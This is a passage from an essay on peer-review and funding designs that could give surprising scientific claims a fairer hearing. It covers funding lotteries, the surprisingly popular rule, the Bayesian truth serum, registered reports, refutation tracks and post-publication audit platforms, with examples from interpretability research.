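Some funders choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers consider good enough. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany did this from 2017 for a programme of risky projects. Knoke describes the process in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, on the foundation's website. In each round, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals. The foundation then put all the fundable proposals into a drum, including those the jury had already chosen, and drew the same number at random.

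About 60% of the projects led to publications, whether the jury or a lottery had selected them. If the jury had been good at finding the best of the fundable proposals, its choices should have done better. But publishing something is an easy standard to meet, and the result doesn't show which group made the more important discoveries.

The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme combines a lottery with anonymous applications. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of applicants. Among those whose proposals the jury funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those whose proposals were in the lottery and 40% of those whose proposals the jury had rejected. The first two groups were small (30 and 39 people), but the results show no sign that this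 jury avoided risk.

Vingre and colleagues also report that, within the lottery, applicants with more unusual publication records were more likely to win, and they credit the lottery. The lottery can't fully explain this, because a fair draw gives every proposal the same chance. It can remove a preference for conventional applicants without creating one for unusual applicants. Luck or a flaw in the comparison may explain the pattern.

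About a fifth of the funded researchers said that their original approach had failed, though Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* puts the share at around a quarter. The fund keeps these failures affordable by limiting grants to between €50,000 and €175,000. Around half of applicants thought the lottery increased the risk of funding low-quality projects.

In both programmes, a proposal has to satisfy reviewers before it can enter the draw, so a lottery does little for an idea that they all consider wrong. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) studied the reverse order, in which only proposals that win a lottery go on to review. This scheme cut estimated costs by 68%, and the number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%, but an unpopular idea that wins the draw still faces the same reviewers.

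### When a minority knows something

If most reviewers are wrong about a finding, reviewers' predictions of each other's answers may still show which side knows more. Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, each reviewer says whether the finding is real and predicts what share of reviewers will say that it is. The rule picks the answer that is more common than the reviewers predicted. If 30% of reviewers call a finding real but the average prediction was 15%, the rule accepts the finding, although 70% voted against it.

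To see why this can work, suppose all reviewers initially give the finding a 32% chance of being real and know that the evidence would convince 30% of them if it is real and 5% if it isn't. Since nobody is certain whether the finding is real, everyone predicts that the share convinced will be between 5% and 30%, while the actual share is either 5% or 30%.

| | Finding is real | Finding is not real |
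|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who call it real | 30% | 5% |
| Average prediction | 15% | 12% |

In both cases, comparing the two rows gives the right answer, whereas a majority vote would always reject the finding.

The rule depends on reviewers knowing roughly how opinion would divide in each case. If 30% of reviewers belonged to an enthusiastic school with a mistaken theory, and the others underestimated its size, the numbers could look the same and the rule would accept a false finding. The rule also needs more reviewers than most papers get. With three reviewers, a single vote in favour is 33%, which exceeds a prediction of 15%, so one supporter is enough for acceptance, as under a champion rule.

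Reviewers could also cheat by voting for a paper and predicting that nobody else will. An earlier method of Prelec's, the Bayesian truth serum (2004), discourages this by giving each person a score:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $k$ is the person's own answer, $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is the person's own prediction of it. The positive number $\alpha$ sets how much predictions count.

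The first term rewards answers that are more common than predicted. In the example, "real" earns $\log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69$, and "not real" earns $\log(0.70/0.85) = -0.19$. A reviewer who doubts the finding has no reason to expect that bonus, because her own doubts suggest that the evidence convinced few others. The second term penalises bad predictions. With $\alpha = 1$, an honest supporter who predicts 23% "real" answers loses about 0.01, while a cheat who predicts 1% loses 0.78, more than the 0.69 bonus.

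In a large group with shared background beliefs, honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest. People can still cheat by coordinating their answers, and the score only matters to those who have something to gain from it.

In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec tested the serum in a survey of over 2,000 psychologists about bad research practices. They told some participants that more truthful answers, as measured by the serum, would mean a larger donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the rest.

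Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the surprisingly popular rule on questions with known answers, covering US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, for instance, while those who know better also know that they are in the minority. Rutchick and colleagues found in 2020 that the rule did only slightly better than other methods at forecasting sports results and elections, and only with experts' predictions. A new claim about a neural network may be more like a forecast than a question about state capitals, because perhaps none of the reviewers knows the answer.

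### Who is on the panel

A venue can choose different reviewers instead of reweighting their votes. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports a field experiment with NASA in which 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs for a robotic arm. Evaluators with expertise in several of the relevant fields rated the designs as more novel than single-field specialists did, but about equally feasible. Evaluators from neighbouring fields gave higher ratings for both novelty and feasibility.

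Judging by their 3,007 comments, the evaluators seem to have worked in two stages, first checking whether a design could work at all and then considering how to improve it. The paper recommends using specialists for the first stage and people with broader expertise for the second. An interpretability conference could similarly ask a circuits specialist to check the patching experiments, and someone who also knows statistics or neuroscience to judge what the result adds.

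However, these are differences in ratings, and a high rating for novelty doesn't make a design good. The evaluators from neighbouring fields may just have been lenient, and the paper describes them as less rigorous. If a venue relied on such evaluators, authors could word a weak paper so that it was sent to outsiders.

### Deciding before the results are in

Reviewers can't penalise an unwelcome result if they haven't seen it. For a registered report, they assess the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

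In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found in 2021 that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Also in 2021, Soderberg and colleagues had 353 researchers rate registered reports and similar ordinary papers. The registered reports scored considerably higher for rigour and about the same for novelty. But authors choose this format, so the differences may come from more careful authors or riskier hypotheses. Better evidence may come from PRIME, a project listed in UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025), which plans randomised trials of two-stage review.

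A registered report would suit a prediction like the one about head 9.9 and company names, where a researcher can fix the thresholds in advance. But the researcher could easily cheat by running the experiment first, which takes minutes on GPT-2 small, and then submitting it as a plan. Reviewers could prevent this by choosing the test sentences themselves, or by asking for the same test on a model the researcher hasn't studied.

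Reviewers might also reject the plan because they think the hypothesis is silly, so it could face the same penalty for novelty that grant proposals may face. A researcher who already has a strange result may do better to show it and register only the follow-up experiment.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and write down each side's predictions beforehand. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this in a study of 256 people that *Nature* published in 2025. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories but didn't end the dispute. In 2023, after the first results came out, 124 researchers signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience.

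Supporters can protect a theory by committing only to predictions whose failure wouldn't refute it. The method also requires defenders of the accepted view to take part, and they are more likely to agree if the critic is well known than if the critic is a student. The two teams that disagreed about how networks multiply group elements would have been good candidates, because they studied nearly identical networks and could have agreed on which neurons to change.

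### Claims, evidence and refutations

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, tries to keep reviewers' tastes out of the decision. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. The paper doesn't have to be novel or important. This helps dissenters with good evidence, but reviewers can still demand more evidence for claims they dislike, and authors can get a weak paper through by claiming very little.

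Even at TMLR, criticism can be hard to publish. *Position*, the 2025 paper that lists important work rejected by conferences, mentions one author who chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies and still had to push back forcefully against indifferent reviewers. Another researcher found that a new training algorithm looked good only because its authors had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. He posted this on Twitter and never wrote it up because he thought other researchers wouldn't value a paper on it.

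*Position* proposes that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, whether it concerns a central claim and whether it helps future research. They would also give credit for overturning influential work or widely held beliefs. The criticised paper's authors would have a chance to respond, and each critique would be linked to the paper it criticises.

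Such a track might encourage people to attack famous papers or exaggerate small flaws. Refutations can also be wrong. *Position* describes one that initially claimed a method for defending image classifiers against attack wasn't robust. Its authors later found mistakes in their own experiments and revised their claims. Involving the challenged paper's authors in the review could catch such mistakes early, but it also gives some influence to people with a stake in the accepted result.

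NeurIPS published this proposal in 2025 and has since adopted a narrower measure, an official track for reproducibility studies at its 2026 conference. In *MLRC 2026* (2026), the organisers write that the usual emphasis on novelty doesn't reward such work, and that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that TMLR accept a study first and that the study concern papers published since 2025. A new challenge to the 2022 circuit for the Mary sentence would apparently not qualify, although older findings have had the most time to become consensus. The track also requires reproducibility to be the main focus, which might exclude a paper that accepts all the original measurements and disputes only their interpretation.

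### Reviewing a finding after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes that interpretability researchers keep reviewing findings after publication, on a public platform. Researchers could post failed replications, partial results and objections to a single graph, and attach their code. Much of this material already exists in places where few people will find it. For example, a commenter on a blog post about the Mary circuit reported that a different test recovered only fractions of the effect.

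The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If several explanations assume that the same MLP layer is unimportant and somebody shows that it matters, everyone following those explanations would get a warning. A dissenter could then challenge one shared assumption instead of arguing with each paper separately.

Over time, users would turn the lessons from these discussions into guidelines for auditing studies. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and backed by evidence, as "guides, not doctrines". They also say the guidelines should reflect expert consensus, and suggest choosing experts by reputation and references. The platform would hide heavily downvoted content in some views, though users could choose to see everything.

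Whether this would protect dissent depends on the guidelines. Some of the paper's example guidelines call for a test, such as repeating the analysis on a random network. A rule like this helps an unknown researcher with a strange result, because she can show that she met the standard, and a sceptic has to say which test she failed.

Other examples describe what a good answer looks like. One is to remove any component that a circuit doesn't need for the target behaviour. Researchers who applied this literally would delete the backup heads from the Mary circuit, since those heads matter only when other heads are missing. Another guideline on the list is to test explanations by knocking out components in several different ways, which would reveal the backup heads. But people could write that guideline only because somebody had already discovered that networks have backups, and the next unexpected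 finding won't have a guideline yet.

Lan and colleagues also describe an imaginary audit of a medical study. The auditors reject its central claim because the effect nearly disappears when they measure the gap between the scores for two answers instead of the probability of one. They may be right to reject it, but the two metrics capture different things, and a fixed rule about which to use could turn an ordinary disagreement into a failed audit. Lan and colleagues accept that flexibility must be balanced against minimum requirements. The platform has no users yet, so nobody knows how its voters would treat an unpopular claim.

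### The price of more surprises

Most of these designs make it easier to publish false surprises as well as true ones. Suppose that each of three reviewers, judging independently, would be convinced by 40% of true surprising papers and 10% of false ones. A majority rule requires at least two convinced reviewers, and a champion rule requires at least one. A third option is to give a paper with a champion an independent test, which true claims pass 80% of the time and false ones 5%. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 surprising papers if 46% are true (the earlier estimate for claims with one positive result) and if only 5% are true.

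| Rule | True papers accepted (of 460) | False papers accepted (of 540) | True papers accepted (of 50) | False papers accepted (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 162 | 15 | 18 | 27 |
| Champion | 361 | 146 | 39 | 257 |
| Champion, then test | 289 | 7 | 31 | 13 |

If 46% of the papers are true, switching from a majority to a champion adds 199 true findings and 131 false ones. That could be worthwhile if other researchers check new claims quickly, but not if they spend years building on them. If only 5% are true, the switch adds about 11 false findings for every true one, which is hard to justify.

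In both cases, the venue accepts more true papers and fewer false ones with the extra test than under the majority rule. The probabilities are invented, but the result makes sense because the champion only keeps a paper under consideration until there is better evidence. This also limits the damage a biased or mistaken champion can do.

The drawback is that the venue would have to test 507 papers in the first case and 297 in the second. AI agents that rerun code could do some of this work cheaply, but someone would still have to design the independent tests.
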